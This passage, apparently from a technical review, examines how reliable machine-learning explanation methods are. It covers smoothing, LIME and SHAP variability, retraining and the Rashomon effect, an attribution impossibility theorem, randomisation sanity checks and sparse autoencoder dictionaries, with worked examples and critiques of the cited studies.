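More smoothing is not always better, even for large changes. When Yeh and colleagues increased the smoothing radius from 0.1 to 2.0 on MNIST, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose.

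Too much smoothing brings in behaviour from inputs that are too far away to matter. At (1.00, 0.50), the gradient of max(x1, x2) is (1, 0), and x2 has no effect until it has risen by 0.50. Smoothing with a standard deviation of 1 changes the gradient to (0.64, 0.36). The smoothed gradient implies that raising x2 by 0.1 will add 0.036 to the output, but the output will not change.

Yeh and colleagues defend smoothing with an artificial function whose output changes with only its first input over one stretch and only its second over the next, alternating across the whole plane. At (20, 11.9) the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the second input appears irrelevant. But raising the second input to 15.9 lifts the output to 18. An attribution of (0.5, 0.5), which is roughly what very wide smoothing produces, predicts this rise exactly. The example suits smoothing unusually well because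 the two inputs alternate evenly everywhere, whereas max switches between them at only one bend.

A small experiment suggests that people may not notice a modest gain in fidelity. Yeh and colleagues trained two classifiers on captioned pictures of birds and frogs. One relied only on the picture and the other only on the caption, and 16 people had to tell from an explanation which of the two the model had used.

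| Explanation | Infidelity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| Smoothed gradient | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Attribution with the lowest infidelity | 0.00 | 88% |

Guessing would score 50%. Each explanation received 32 answers, so the gap between the gradient and its smoothed version is a single answer. The attribution in the last row had an advantage because the researchers designed it around the two halves of the image that people had to choose between.

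### An explainer that never changes

The second reason Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give for robustness has a gap, because the constant explainer described earlier is perfectly robust, but nobody could use it in place of the model.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* compares a constant explainer with gradient times input and two simplified alternatives. The stability score in the table compares explanations at successive time steps, with 1 meaning no change. To measure usefulness, the researchers fitted a linear model to each explainer's highest-ranked features and calculated R², the share of variation the model accounts for.

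| Explainer | Stability over time | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Average attribution | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Label only | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Gradient times input | 0.21 | 0.87 |

The paper concludes that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. But the table suggests that one kind of reliability, stability over time, is not necessary, since the most useful explainer was the least stable. The input changes from one time step to the next, so some of the changes in its explanations may be correct.

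The constant explainer also makes the paper's main results harder to interpret. The paper's favoured method, MCIR, changes by exactly zero in all twelve tests, which cover three datasets and four kinds of variation. According to a footnote, these values are zero "by construction". The paper maintains that MCIR does respond to the model and the input, but the zeros are not evidence of this, because a constant explainer would produce them too.

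Some explainers depend on the model less than they seem to. Yeh and colleagues replaced the final layer of an image classifier with random numbers and measured the rank correlation between the explanations before and after. When they ignored the signs of the attributions, as many heatmaps do, the correlation was 0.57 for gradients and 0.62 for smoothed gradients. With the signs included, it fell to 0.17 and 0.10. A heatmap without signs can therefore look stable partly because it reflects the image rather than the model.

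Philosophers have tried to rule out such methods by definition. *How can we trust opaque systems?* requires a robust method to give similar explanations for similar cases and distinct explanations for distinct cases, where a case is an input together with its output. The constant explainer fails the second condition, as does a saliency method that produced nearly the same map for two radically different predictions, an example the paper takes from earlier work.

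The second condition is too strict, however. The gradient of 2·x1 + x2 is (2, 1) at every input, even when the outputs are very different, and it describes the function perfectly. The paper offers a softer version in which distinct cases only rarely share an explanation, but a linear model fails that too, because all of its cases share one. The paper also allows exceptions for regions where explanations should agree, but to use them a tester would need to know in advance where the model behaves the same way, which is the kind of thing the explainer was supposed to reveal.

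Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a more ambitious claim for robustness in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. They argue that robust interpretations should help to uncover causally faithful ones, and that findings that hold across different interpretations should reveal what drives the model's behaviour. Their own example complicates this claim. A translation model translates "the doctor" with the masculine Spanish article, and one neuron controls that choice. Because every doctor in the training data is male and every man is a doctor, the neuron might detect doctors, which would suggest bias, or men, which would not. Lee and colleagues accept that both readings can be reproducible and that only predictions about unfamiliar inputs can decide between them.

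Stability is evidence of fidelity only if an unfaithful explanation would probably have changed. Constant explanations, heavily smoothed explanations and consistent misreadings of a neuron would all have stayed the same.

### Debugging and understanding

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider whether an explainer should be robust when the model is not. They imagine an image classifier that relies on both the object and background noise, though the noise matters only for some images. For debugging, they say, the explanation should probably include the noisy pixels, because the engineer wants to trace the output back to everything that influenced it. If the aim is to understand the model and the phenomenon it represents, the explanation should include only what the model uses consistently across similar images, so it may have to be more robust than the model.

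The first half of this reply is convincing, because an engineer who wants to know why the classifier failed on one photograph needs to see what influenced its output, however erratic those influences are. The second half is less convincing, because showing the object clearly and describing the classifier accurately are different aims. Leaving out the noise may give a clearer picture of the object, but it makes the classifier look more sensible than it is.

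Consistency is also a poor guide to whether a feature belongs to the phenomenon. The classifier that separated wolves from huskies by the snow used the snow consistently, so a robust explainer would keep the snow in its explanation. But some real phenomena change abruptly. If a lender may not lend to anyone under 18, a correct model treats an applicant the day before their eighteenth birthday differently from one the day after, and an explanation that smooths out this difference hides the rule.

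The right degree of robustness seems to depend on the task. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues, 2024) cites user studies in which people did better with faithful explanations when auditing models for compliance and with robust ones when answering what-if questions. The second result makes sense if the questions involved fairly large changes. But tasks do not divide neatly into debugging and understanding, because people did better with smooth explanations when looking for bias in a model, which is a form of debugging. Smooth explanations give similar scores to neighbouring features, such as adjacent pixels.

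### Setting the balance explicitly

Tadesse and colleagues report that adjusting the width of SmoothGrad's noise can change faithfulness and robustness in unintuitive ways. They instead define a penalty for each property, let the user choose the weights, and calculate the attributions with the smallest total penalty. They consider faithfulness, robustness, smoothness and simplicity, and state that no explanation can be best on all four unless the function is linear. For the linear function 2·x1 + x2, the attribution (2, 1) is perfect on at least two of the four, faithfulness and robustness.

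For max, the user has to give something up. Let u be the attribution at (1.00, 0.99) and v the attribution at (0.99, 1.00). If faithfulness means matching the gradient, a two-input version of the method minimises

‖u − (1, 0)‖² + ‖v − (0, 1)‖² + λ‖u − v‖².

The first two terms penalise departures from the true gradients and the third penalises instability. A larger λ gives more weight to robustness.

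| λ | u | v | Lipschitz ratio for the pair | Squared error at each input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.67) | 33 | 0.22 |
| 10 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 4.8 | 0.45 |
| No limit | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.50 |

Every gain in robustness reduces fidelity. x1 and x2 also still swap ranks until the attributions become identical, as with smoothing.

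The method makes the choice visible, which is better than a noise setting with unclear effects, but it gives the user no basis for choosing λ. Subhash and colleagues recommend maximising robustness subject to a minimum level of faithfulness. That may be easier to apply, since an auditor can more readily say how much error is acceptable than how much a unit of stability is worth. If the auditor accepts a squared error of up to 0.22 at each input, the best achievable ratio is 33, as in the second row. In both approaches, the conflict between stability and faithfulness depends on the definition of faithfulness. The smoothed gradient was both more stable and more faithful than the plain one when faithfulness was measured by predictions for changes of standard deviation 0.1.

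### Comparing only inputs with similar outputs

A different response is to change which inputs count as similar. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that ordinary tests penalize the explainer for the model's weaknesses. Two images may look alike to a person, but if the network processes them differently, their explanations should differ too. When Kiourti and colleagues added random noise of up to 0.05 to the pixels of one image, the classifier mislabelled about half of the noisy copies. With noise of up to 0.06, it mislabelled 85%.

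Kiourti and colleagues therefore count two inputs as similar only if they are within a distance ρ of each other and the model's logits (raw scores) for the predicted class differ by no more than δ. Output similarity-based robustness (OSR) is the average distance between an input's attribution and those of similar inputs, so lower values are better. To find similar inputs, they train a generative adversarial network for each image, in which one network generates images and another is trained to distinguish them from the original.

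The second condition avoids penalising an explainer when the model itself is unstable. If a tiny change to a scan cuts the score for "tumour" from 9 to 2, a small δ excludes the pair, so their explanations may differ. But the proposal does not help with the running example. If the output of max is the score, it is 1.00 at both inputs, so they count as similar even when δ is zero, and the gradient still flips between them.

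It can even give the gradient a slightly worse score. The inputs within 0.1 of (1.00, 0.99) whose output is almost exactly 1.00 lie along the two sides of the right angle described earlier, with about 47% of them on the side where the gradient is (0, 1). If the test inputs are spread evenly along both sides, the OSR of the gradient is 0.67, compared with an ordinary average sensitivity of 0.64 over the whole disc.

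The experiments also relax the condition that makes the proposal distinctive. Kiourti and colleagues choose a high δ to capture a wide range of similar images, so the main restriction left on the output is that the class must stay the same, which earlier tests already required. One term in the generator's training objective, as printed, also works against the definition. It penalises an image until its score has fallen by at least δ, which pushes scores away from the original.

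To avoid penalizing the gradient of max, a test would have to detect that the model had changed its mechanism. Subhash and colleagues describe a 2022 measure that comes closer, because it compares the relative change in the explanation with the relative change in the model's internal values. If max is written as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), the ReLU unit's value falls by 100% between the two inputs, from 0.01 to 0, so the measure would treat the inputs as far apart even though their outputs are identical. But if the same function is written as x1 + ReLU(x2 − x1), the unit starts at 0 and its relative change is undefined. The gradient (1, 0) also contains a zero, so the measure would have to be modified before it could be applied here.

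## Reliability across repeated runs and retrained models

An explanation can change for the same input when someone reruns the explainer on the same model, retrains the model with a different random seed, or alters the model's parameters slightly, for example by updating it with a month of new data. If only the explainer was rerun, any difference between the two explanations comes from the explainer rather than the model. After retraining or an update, the model itself is different, so a different explanation may be correct.

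### Rerunning the explainer

LIME's explanations vary from run to run because it draws its altered copies at random. Suppose the simplified version from earlier explains max at (1.00, 0.99) with copies of standard deviation 0.1. With unlimited copies, the slopes would be 0.53 for x1 and 0.47 for x2. With 100 copies, each slope has a standard error of about 0.06, and x2 gets a larger slope than x1 in about 29% of runs, compared with about 4% of runs with 1,000 copies.

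Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, measured LIME's consistency across runs on artificial data with eight features. A decision tree divided the data into six regions, and a different set of three features decided the label in each. They trained a random forest on the data, ran LIME 100 times on one point in each region, and recorded the three features it selected. The selection varied between runs. In some regions, LIME also favoured the features that separate the regions over those that decide the label there. When they narrowed the neighbourhood tenfold for one point, LIME mostly found the right features.

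In 50 runs on a random forest trained to imitate the COMPAS risk scores, LIME consistently selected the same five features, including race and age, for both defendants tested. Zhang and colleagues considered these explanations trustworthy because the runs agreed. But LIME often selected the wrong features on the artificial data, which is a reason for caution.

The width of the neighbourhood also affects reliability. Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, found that widening it made LIME's coefficients more consistent between runs but made the explanation fit the model less well. They explain that a regression can estimate a slope more precisely when the inputs are more spread out. Their method lets the user choose a minimum fit, such as an R² of 0.9, and then searches for the widest neighbourhood that achieves it.

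That reasoning holds only if the scatter around the fitted plane stays the same, but a wider neighbourhood usually includes more of the model's nonlinearity. For max, the scatter grows in proportion to the width. If the copies have a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.1, the standard error with 100 copies is still about 0.06, but the true slopes are almost equal, so x2 comes first in 48% of runs. Standard LIME may do better because it draws points from the range of the whole dataset, and widening its neighbourhood gives weight to more of them.

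SHAP has a similar problem when it relies on sampling. Many versions replace the single baseline with a background, a random sample of real records that supplies values for the switched-off features. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of a loan applicant whom a model rejects with high confidence. In one run, the main reasons are the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration, while in another run on the same model they are savings, the checking account and credit history.

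They repeated the calculation with five different backgrounds of 100 records, and separately retrained the model with the explainer's settings fixed. Retraining generally caused more disagreement than rerunning the explainer on the two smaller datasets (392 and 988 records), while rerunning the explainer caused more on the two larger ones (about 45,000 records each). The experiment did not fully separate the two effects, because the seeds did not fully control which combinations of features SHAP sampled.

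Some of this disagreement comes from a change in the quantity that SHAP estimates rather than from estimation error. That quantity depends on the background, just as the Shapley values of max depended on the baseline. Summarising the background by a few cluster centres made the runs agree more closely, but Hwang and colleagues found that the results could then differ sharply from those obtained with the full background.

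Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) report a much better result for SHAP in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*. They ran each explainer 50 times on 50 inputs from each of four datasets and counted how many of the top features had clearly separate scores. On random forests, SHAP did at least as well as LIME for 74% of inputs in one dataset and for 96% to 100% in the others. In two datasets, its scores were practically identical in every run. They gave SHAP and LIME the same background dataset, so they probably held it fixed, whereas Hwang and colleagues varied it.

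A company can make an explanation repeatable by fixing the random seed. The applicant then gets the same three reasons every time, but another seed might have produced three different ones. Explainers that must themselves be trained add another source of variation. For example, sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal values down into a dictionary of features, can learn different dictionaries from different seeds.

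### Retraining the model

Suppose that features x1 and x2 are equal in every record, perhaps because two databases store the same income. The models f = x1 and g = x2 then make identical predictions on these records, and training could produce either. At the input (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), the Shapley values are (1, 0) for f and (0, 1) for g. Both explanations are correct because the models use different features. If an error in one database changes the input to (1, 0), f returns 1 and g returns 0.

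The average of the two attributions, (0.5, 0.5), describes a third model, (x1 + x2)/2, rather than either of the original two. This third model fits the data just as well. All three belong to a Rashomon set, a collection of models that fit the same data almost equally well.

Real features are rarely identical, but some are highly correlated. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, trained 50 XGBoost models to classify breast tumours from 30 measurements. Two of these, the "worst perimeter" and "worst area" of the cell nuclei, have a correlation of 0.98. Their flip rate, or how often retraining reverses their order of importance, was 48%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

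Of the 435 pairs of measurements, 37% had a flip rate above 10%. However, the researchers also used a different test set to calculate each model's SHAP values. When they used the same test set for all the models, the share fell to 23%.

For neural networks, 87% of pairs were unstable. To find out how much of this instability came from SHAP's own sampling, Caraker and colleagues kept one network fixed and reran SHAP 20 times. Only 11% of pairs were unstable with 50 background records, and 4% with 200. Retraining was therefore the main cause, as Hwang and colleagues' work would suggest for a dataset of 569 records. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) cites a related 2023 finding that explanations within a Rashomon set tend to agree more as the training data grow.

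### The attribution impossibility theorem

Caraker and colleagues argue that no better explainer can remove this kind of disagreement. Their theorem concerns rankings of features by overall importance. Let φj(f) be the importance of feature j in model f, such as its average absolute SHAP value, and let j ≻ k mean that the ranking places j above k. They define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to f if j ≻ k whenever φj(f) > φk(f).
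- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if, for every pair of features, either j ≻ k or k ≻ j.

A class of models has the Rashomon property if, for any two features j and k in the same correlated group, it contains a model f with φj(f) > φk(f) and a model f′ with φk(f′) > φj(f′). The models x1 and x2 are such a pair. The theorem is that if a class has this property, no ranking can be stable, complete and faithful to all its models.

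The proof is short:

1. Take two features j and k, and the models f and f′ that order them differently.
2. Because the ranking is complete, it places one feature above the other. Suppose that j ≻ k.
3. Because the ranking is stable, j ≻ k also applies to f′.
4. But φk(f′) > φj(f′), so faithfulness to f′ requires k ≻ j, which is a contradiction. If the ranking had placed k first, f would have produced the same contradiction.

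Caraker and colleagues also wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The core theorem assumes only the Rashomon property and nothing about how models are trained. Their full formalisation contains 305 theorems and uses 16 axioms. Writing it exposed two contradictions in an earlier version of the axioms.

The theorem is correct, but the slogan "pick two" does not fit these definitions. Faithfulness to f requires j ≻ k, and faithfulness to f′ requires k ≻ j, so no single ranking can satisfy both, even if it is incomplete. Allowing ties doesn't help, because f requires j to rank strictly above k.

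If faithfulness means only that the ranking never contradicts a model, any two of the three properties can hold without the third. A tie between x1 and x2 is faithful and stable but incomplete. Using f's own ranking is faithful to f and complete, but the ranking changes when g replaces f. Putting x1 first for both models is stable and complete but contradicts g. Caraker and colleagues switch to this weaker meaning when they propose their remedy, since they count a tie as faithful.

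### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem depends mainly on its definition of stability, which requires one ranking for all models, even those that rely on different features. An appendix to the paper calls this version "trivially impossible". The theorem still allows x1 to be ranked first for f and x2 first for g, and it covers small changes in attributions only when they reverse an order. A bank can have a faithful and complete ranking for one fixed model, but it may have to give customers a different explanation after the next retraining.

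Correlation is also not enough to make the order flip. In the breast tumour data, mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82 but a flip rate of only 2%, because one is clearly more important. In a set of 32,581 loans, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable. The argument that the Rashomon property is inevitable relies on symmetry. If two features play interchangeable roles and training does not favour either one, each is equally likely to come first. The same argument would apply to two uncorrelated features with equal effects.

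It is less clear how much the features' true effects must differ before the order of the features is stable. For a correlation of 0.9 and true effects that differ by 0.2, the flip rate is 48% in one of the paper's tables and 0% in another.

The paper also predicts how unevenly boosted trees will use two correlated features. Boosting trains trees one after another, each on the errors left by the earlier ones. The feature chosen first takes most of the signal the two share, leaving less for the other. In the idealised calculation, with T trees and a correlation of ρ, the first feature gets T/(2 − ρ²) splits and the other gets (1 − ρ²)T/(2 − ρ²). The predicted ratio is therefore 1/(1 − ρ²), or 5.26 when ρ = 0.9, but the measured ratios were much smaller.

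| Levels of splits per tree | Measured ratio at correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 1.30 |
| 6 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 2.49 |

The idealised formula assumes that a tree captures all of the chosen feature's signal, but a single split captures at most about 64% of the variance of a normally distributed feature. Correcting for this gives a predicted ratio of 2.06, close to the measured 1.99 for one-split trees, but doesn't account for the dip at three levels. Lean can verify that the ratio of 5.26 follows from the assumed split counts, but not that real trees split in this way. The impossibility theorem does not depend on the ratio.

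### How common the instability is

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets. On each one, they trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds and examined every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. They counted a dataset as unstable if at least one such pair had a flip rate above 10%, meaning at least three of the 20 models disagreed with the rest. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

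A dataset counts toward the 68% if retraining can reverse the order of even one pair of correlated features, so datasets with many correlated pairs are more likely to count. The figure is a reasonable estimate of how often at least one such reversal can occur, but not of how often retraining changes the top-ranked feature.

The paper calls the figure a conservative lower bound, because 20 models will often miss a pair whose true disagreement rate is near 10%. That is true of a single pair, but when many pairs are tested, some can cross the threshold by chance. A pair with a true disagreement rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing it. With 20 independent pairs of this kind, the chance that at least one crosses is 79%.

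The rankings also depended on the seed only when training involved some randomness. When every XGBoost tree could use every row and column, the rankings were identical for all 50 seeds. They varied again when the researchers kept this setting and the seed fixed but trained each model on a different 80% of the data. A company can therefore avoid seed dependence by training without random sampling, but its rankings may still change when the data change.

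### Averaging over retrained models

The proposed remedy is DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), which trains M models, calculates each feature's average absolute SHAP value in each model, and averages these values across the models. In its simplest form, the models differ only in their seeds. If the models are independent, the variance of the average is 1/M of the variance for a single model.

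Averaging importance scores over retrained models makes the scores more consistent, but not necessarily the ranking. Suppose that each of 25 retrained models relies entirely on either feature x1 or feature x2, with equal probability. The average importance of x1 will usually be between 0.4 and 0.6, but because the number of models is odd, the two features can never tie. Two teams that each average their own 25 models will therefore disagree about the top feature half the time, just as they would if each had trained one model.

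A reliable report needs a rule for declaring ties. Caraker and colleagues divide the average difference in importance between two features by its standard error and treat the pair as unstable if the result is below 1.96. If 13 of the 25 models rely on x1 and 12 rely on x2, the result is about 0.2, which is a clear tie.

DASH can rank two features that differ slightly in importance if it uses enough models. To get the order wrong no more than 5% of the time, it needs about 2.71σ²/Δ² models, where Δ is the average difference in importance and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. For the perimeter and area of the cell nuclei, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so DASH needs about 120 models.

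In the experiment on this pair, the flip rate was 45% with ten models, 30% with 25 and zero with 50. It reached zero because the researchers had trained only 50 models in total, so every selection of 50 different models was the same. Their formula predicts a flip rate of about 14% with 50 models.

*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), a companion paper, tests a version of DASH that also deliberately varies the training settings. The stability score rose from 0.339 to 0.925 on the breast tumour data, but only from 0.97 to 0.98 on California house prices, where it was already high. A single large model with as many trees as the whole collection had the least reproducible attributions of any method tested, so the benefit seems to come from training the models independently, not from the number of trees.

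*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) separates the noise of retraining one type of model from lasting differences between types of model that make the same predictions. Averaging over retrained boosted trees reduces the noise, but the result still reflects how boosted trees use features, no matter how many seeds are used.

A greater difficulty is that an averaged explanation may not describe the model that made the decision. In Caraker and colleagues' simulation of loan refusals, the main reason given to 43% of 6,602 rejected applicants depended on which of 25 models supplied it. DASH gave every applicant a stable main reason. But if the bank in the running example uses f = x1, an averaged explanation of (0.5, 0.5) suggests to an applicant that correcting x2 would help, when it would have no effect. For debugging a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting that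 model's own SHAP values with a warning about instability. The same seems to apply to a refusal letter, which is meant to explain one particular model's decision.

A bank could avoid the mismatch by also basing its decisions on the average of the models' outputs. The Shapley values of an average output are the average of the models' Shapley values, so (0.5, 0.5) is exactly right for (x1 + x2)/2. The bank would have to average the signed values for each applicant, not the absolute values that DASH uses. It would also have to change the model, which DASH is designed to leave unchanged.

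### Slightly altered parameters and the Explanation Reliability Index

A small update can change an explanation as much as complete retraining can. For example, if an update turns max(x1, x2) into max(x1, x2 + 0.02), the output at (1.00, 0.99) rises only from 1.00 to 1.01, but the gradient changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The Shapley values with a baseline of (0, 0) change only slightly, from (0.505, 0.495) to (0.49, 0.50), though x2 now ranks above x1.

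Caraker and colleagues ran a similar test on DistilBERT, a small language model. They made ten variants by adding random noise to its attention weights, then ranked the words in test sentences by the attention they received. The flip rate was above 10% for 88% of pairs of neighbouring words. When they instead fine-tuned the model with five different seeds, 14.5% of pairs had a flip rate that high. They interpret the noisy variants as representing the full Rashomon set, but that set includes only models that perform well, and a model may no longer perform well after noise is added.

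*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* proposes a general score for such changes, the Explanation Reliability Index (ERI). It rests on four axioms:

1. Small changes to the input should cause only small changes in the explanation.
2. If two features become redundant, such as a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit, merging them before or after computing the explanation should give the same result.
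3. Explanations should change smoothly as the model changes, for example between successive checkpoints, the versions saved during training.
4. A small shift in the distribution of the data should cause only a small shift in the average explanation.

For each kind of change, the drift Δ is the average distance between the old and new explanations. The index is

ERI = 1 / (1 + Δ),

so it is 1 when nothing changes and approaches 0 as the drift grows. In the updated max, the gradient's drift is 1.41 and its index is 0.41. The Shapley values have a drift of 0.016 and an index of 0.98.

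Like the Lipschitz ratio, the index depends on the units. With prices in cents instead of dollars, the index of the Shapley values falls to 0.39, slightly below the gradient's.

Two of the axioms also change when they are defined formally. The third becomes a condition on the formula, whose value must fall smoothly from 1 as drift increases, so no explainer can violate it. Under the second, the merged explanation drops the second feature's attribution. If (x1 + x2)/2 has the attribution (0.5, 0.5), this leaves 0.5, but a model that makes the same predictions from x1 alone would have an attribution of 1. The model f = x1 gets a perfect score on this test, while the equally valid g = x2 gets 0.5 because its attribution is on the dropped feature.

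The benchmark applies the index to EEG recordings of brain activity, movement data from phone sensors and Norwegian electricity demand. The table gives the drift between versions of the model, where lower drift means more reliable.

| Explainer | EEG | Movement | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.682 | 0.323 | 0.931 |
| SHAP | 0.841 | −0.289 | 0.559 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.968 | 0.782 | 0.925 |
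| Random scores | 0.602 | 0.431 | 0.444 |

The paper concludes that popular explainers have widespread reliability failures, but these figures only weakly support that. SHAP's reported drift is −0.289, but drift is an average distance and cannot be negative. That value would also give SHAP an index of 1.41, above the maximum of 1. Random scores beat all three explainers on two of the three datasets, though random scores did much worse when the change was noise in the input.

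For image classification, integrated gradients got an index of 0.987 between versions of the model, compared with 0.59 on the EEG data. The higher index doesn't mean the method was more reliable on images, because attributions spread over thousands of pixels are on a different scale. The paper warns against comparing the two values.

### Explanations that ought to change

An explanation of a network should change, not stay stable, if someone replaces everything the network has learned with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* to test explainers that highlight the important pixels of an image.

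In their main test they randomised a trained network's weights one layer at a time, from the output back to the input, until nothing learned remained. In a variant they randomised only one layer. After each step they compared the new map with the original using rank correlation, calculated with and without the signs of the attributions, and two measures of visual similarity.

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its explanations should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

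Gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from the gradient at the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed. It resembles the gradient but sets negative values to zero as it works back through the ReLU units. Its maps did not change however many layers the researchers randomised, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and guided backpropagation maps together, also failed.

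For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized when the signs of the attributions were included. Without the signs, it stayed high, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized.

Gradient times input can highlight the same pixels even after a model's weights are randomized. For example, at the two-pixel input (0.9, 0.1), the linear model x1 + x2 has an attribution of (0.9, 0.1). If random weights turn the model into −0.8·x1 + 1.2·x2, the attribution becomes (−0.72, 0.12). The sign of the first entry has flipped, but a heatmap without signs still highlights the first pixel because it is brighter. In images of handwritten digits the background is zero, so multiplying by the input leaves the shape of the digit whatever the weights are.

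### Re-examining the randomisation tests

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) complicated these verdicts by finding that the results of weight randomisation depend on the images. If a picture contains only one prominent object, a map that highlights it may look the same for a trained network and a random one, so it is unclear whether the explainer is at fault. The paper therefore used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, where the training task determined which one mattered. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the relevant object and gave a visibly different map for a random network. Both it and the plain gradient passed this modified test, so the paper concluded that the test gave no reason to prefer either method.

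*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves the gradient calculation unmodified produced different maps when the network's weights were randomized. It also suggests that some of the change is just noise, because random weights may make the network less smooth and its gradients noisier. The results also depended on how the researchers chose the random weights.

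Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised its image classifier's weights layer by layer, found little similarity between the old and new maps, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model "sees". The result is too weak to support that conclusion, because it shows at most that the maps depend on the weights. An explainer that returned fresh random numbers every time would also pass, since the correlation between its old and new maps would be about zero.

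An explainer that outputs random numbers would fail a test that reruns it on the same model, but it would pass a test that checks whether explanations change when the model's weights are randomized. An explainer that always gives the same output would pass the first test and fail the second. The two kinds of test are therefore most useful together.

They do not contradict each other either, because retraining preserves a model's predictions on the data and randomisation destroys them. The difficult cases lie in between, such as the switch from f = x1 to g = x2. Someone who wants to know which information in the data predicts the outcome can reasonably ask for the same explanation of both models, but someone who has to explain f's decisions needs an explanation that changes when g replaces f.

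The size of a change in a model's weights does not determine whether its explanation should change. A tiny network that computes a·b·x1 + c·x2 behaves identically with (a, b, c) = (1, 1, 0) and (4, 0.25, 0), so its gradient attribution should stay at (1, 0) even though two of the three weights are very different. Changing only c, from 0 to 0.5, is a smaller change, but x2 now affects the output, so the attribution should become (1, 0.5).

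## Reliability of learned dictionaries of internal features

A sparse autoencoder is itself a trained network, so two people who each train one on the same language model can get different explanations of that model.

### How a sparse autoencoder builds a dictionary

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). A single activation is often hard to interpret because it responds to several unrelated topics. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the whole list, a vector h of d numbers, as a sum of a few entries from a dictionary. Each entry is a direction in activation space, and the dictionary usually has many more than d entries. Researchers usually call these entries features, although they are not inputs to the model.

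An encoder first computes a coefficient for every entry, and a decoder then multiplies each entry by its coefficient and adds up the results:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The columns of W_dec are the dictionary entries. The function σ sets most coefficients to zero and allows none to be negative. In the ReLU design, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + α(z₁ + z₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that discourages using many entries. The TopK design keeps only the k largest coefficients, for example 64 out of 16,384, instead of using a penalty.

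To find out what an entry represents, researchers read the texts on which its coefficient is high, or have a language model read them and write a description. One entry might respond to adverbs such as "often" and "sometimes". But the training objective rewards only accurate and sparse reconstruction, not entries that people can understand or that would appear again on another training run.

### Comparing two dictionaries

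Two runs may learn the same entries in a different order, so researchers have to pair the entries before comparing the dictionaries. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two entries that point the same way, 0 for entries at right angles and −1 for opposites. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Researchers then either count the pairs above a threshold, usually 0.7, or average the similarities. Two entries with a cosine of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart, which is much closer than two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions, whose cosine is typically within about 0.04 of zero.

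A two-dimensional example shows what these measures can miss. Dictionaries A and B each have three entries spaced 120 degrees apart, and B is A rotated by 60 degrees.

| Dictionary | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | a₁ = (1, 0) | a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) | a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87) |
| B | b₁ = (0.5, 0.87) | b₂ = (−1, 0) | b₃ = (0.5, −0.87) |

Either dictionary can produce any point in the plane from at most two entries. The point (0.5, 0.87) is a₁ + a₂ in A but b₁ alone in B, and (1, 0) is a₁ alone in A but b₁ + b₃ in B. The best pairing matches entries 60 degrees apart, so the average similarity is 0.5. No pair reaches 0.7, so by the usual count the dictionaries share no entries, even though they span the same plane.

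Some researchers ignore the sign of the cosine. Every entry in A has an exact opposite in B, so ignoring the sign gives a perfect score. That score is misleading if coefficients cannot be negative, because adding a₁ and adding its opposite change the activation in opposite directions.

Which dictionary a run learns depends on the activations. If they point in all directions equally often, A and B score equally well on the training objective, and the result depends on the random initialization. But if every activation lies along one of A's entries and the autoencoder can use only one entry at a time, A reconstructs (1, 0) exactly, while B's best reconstruction has a squared error of 0.75. Sparsity can therefore single out one dictionary if the activations have the right structure.

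### How many entries recur

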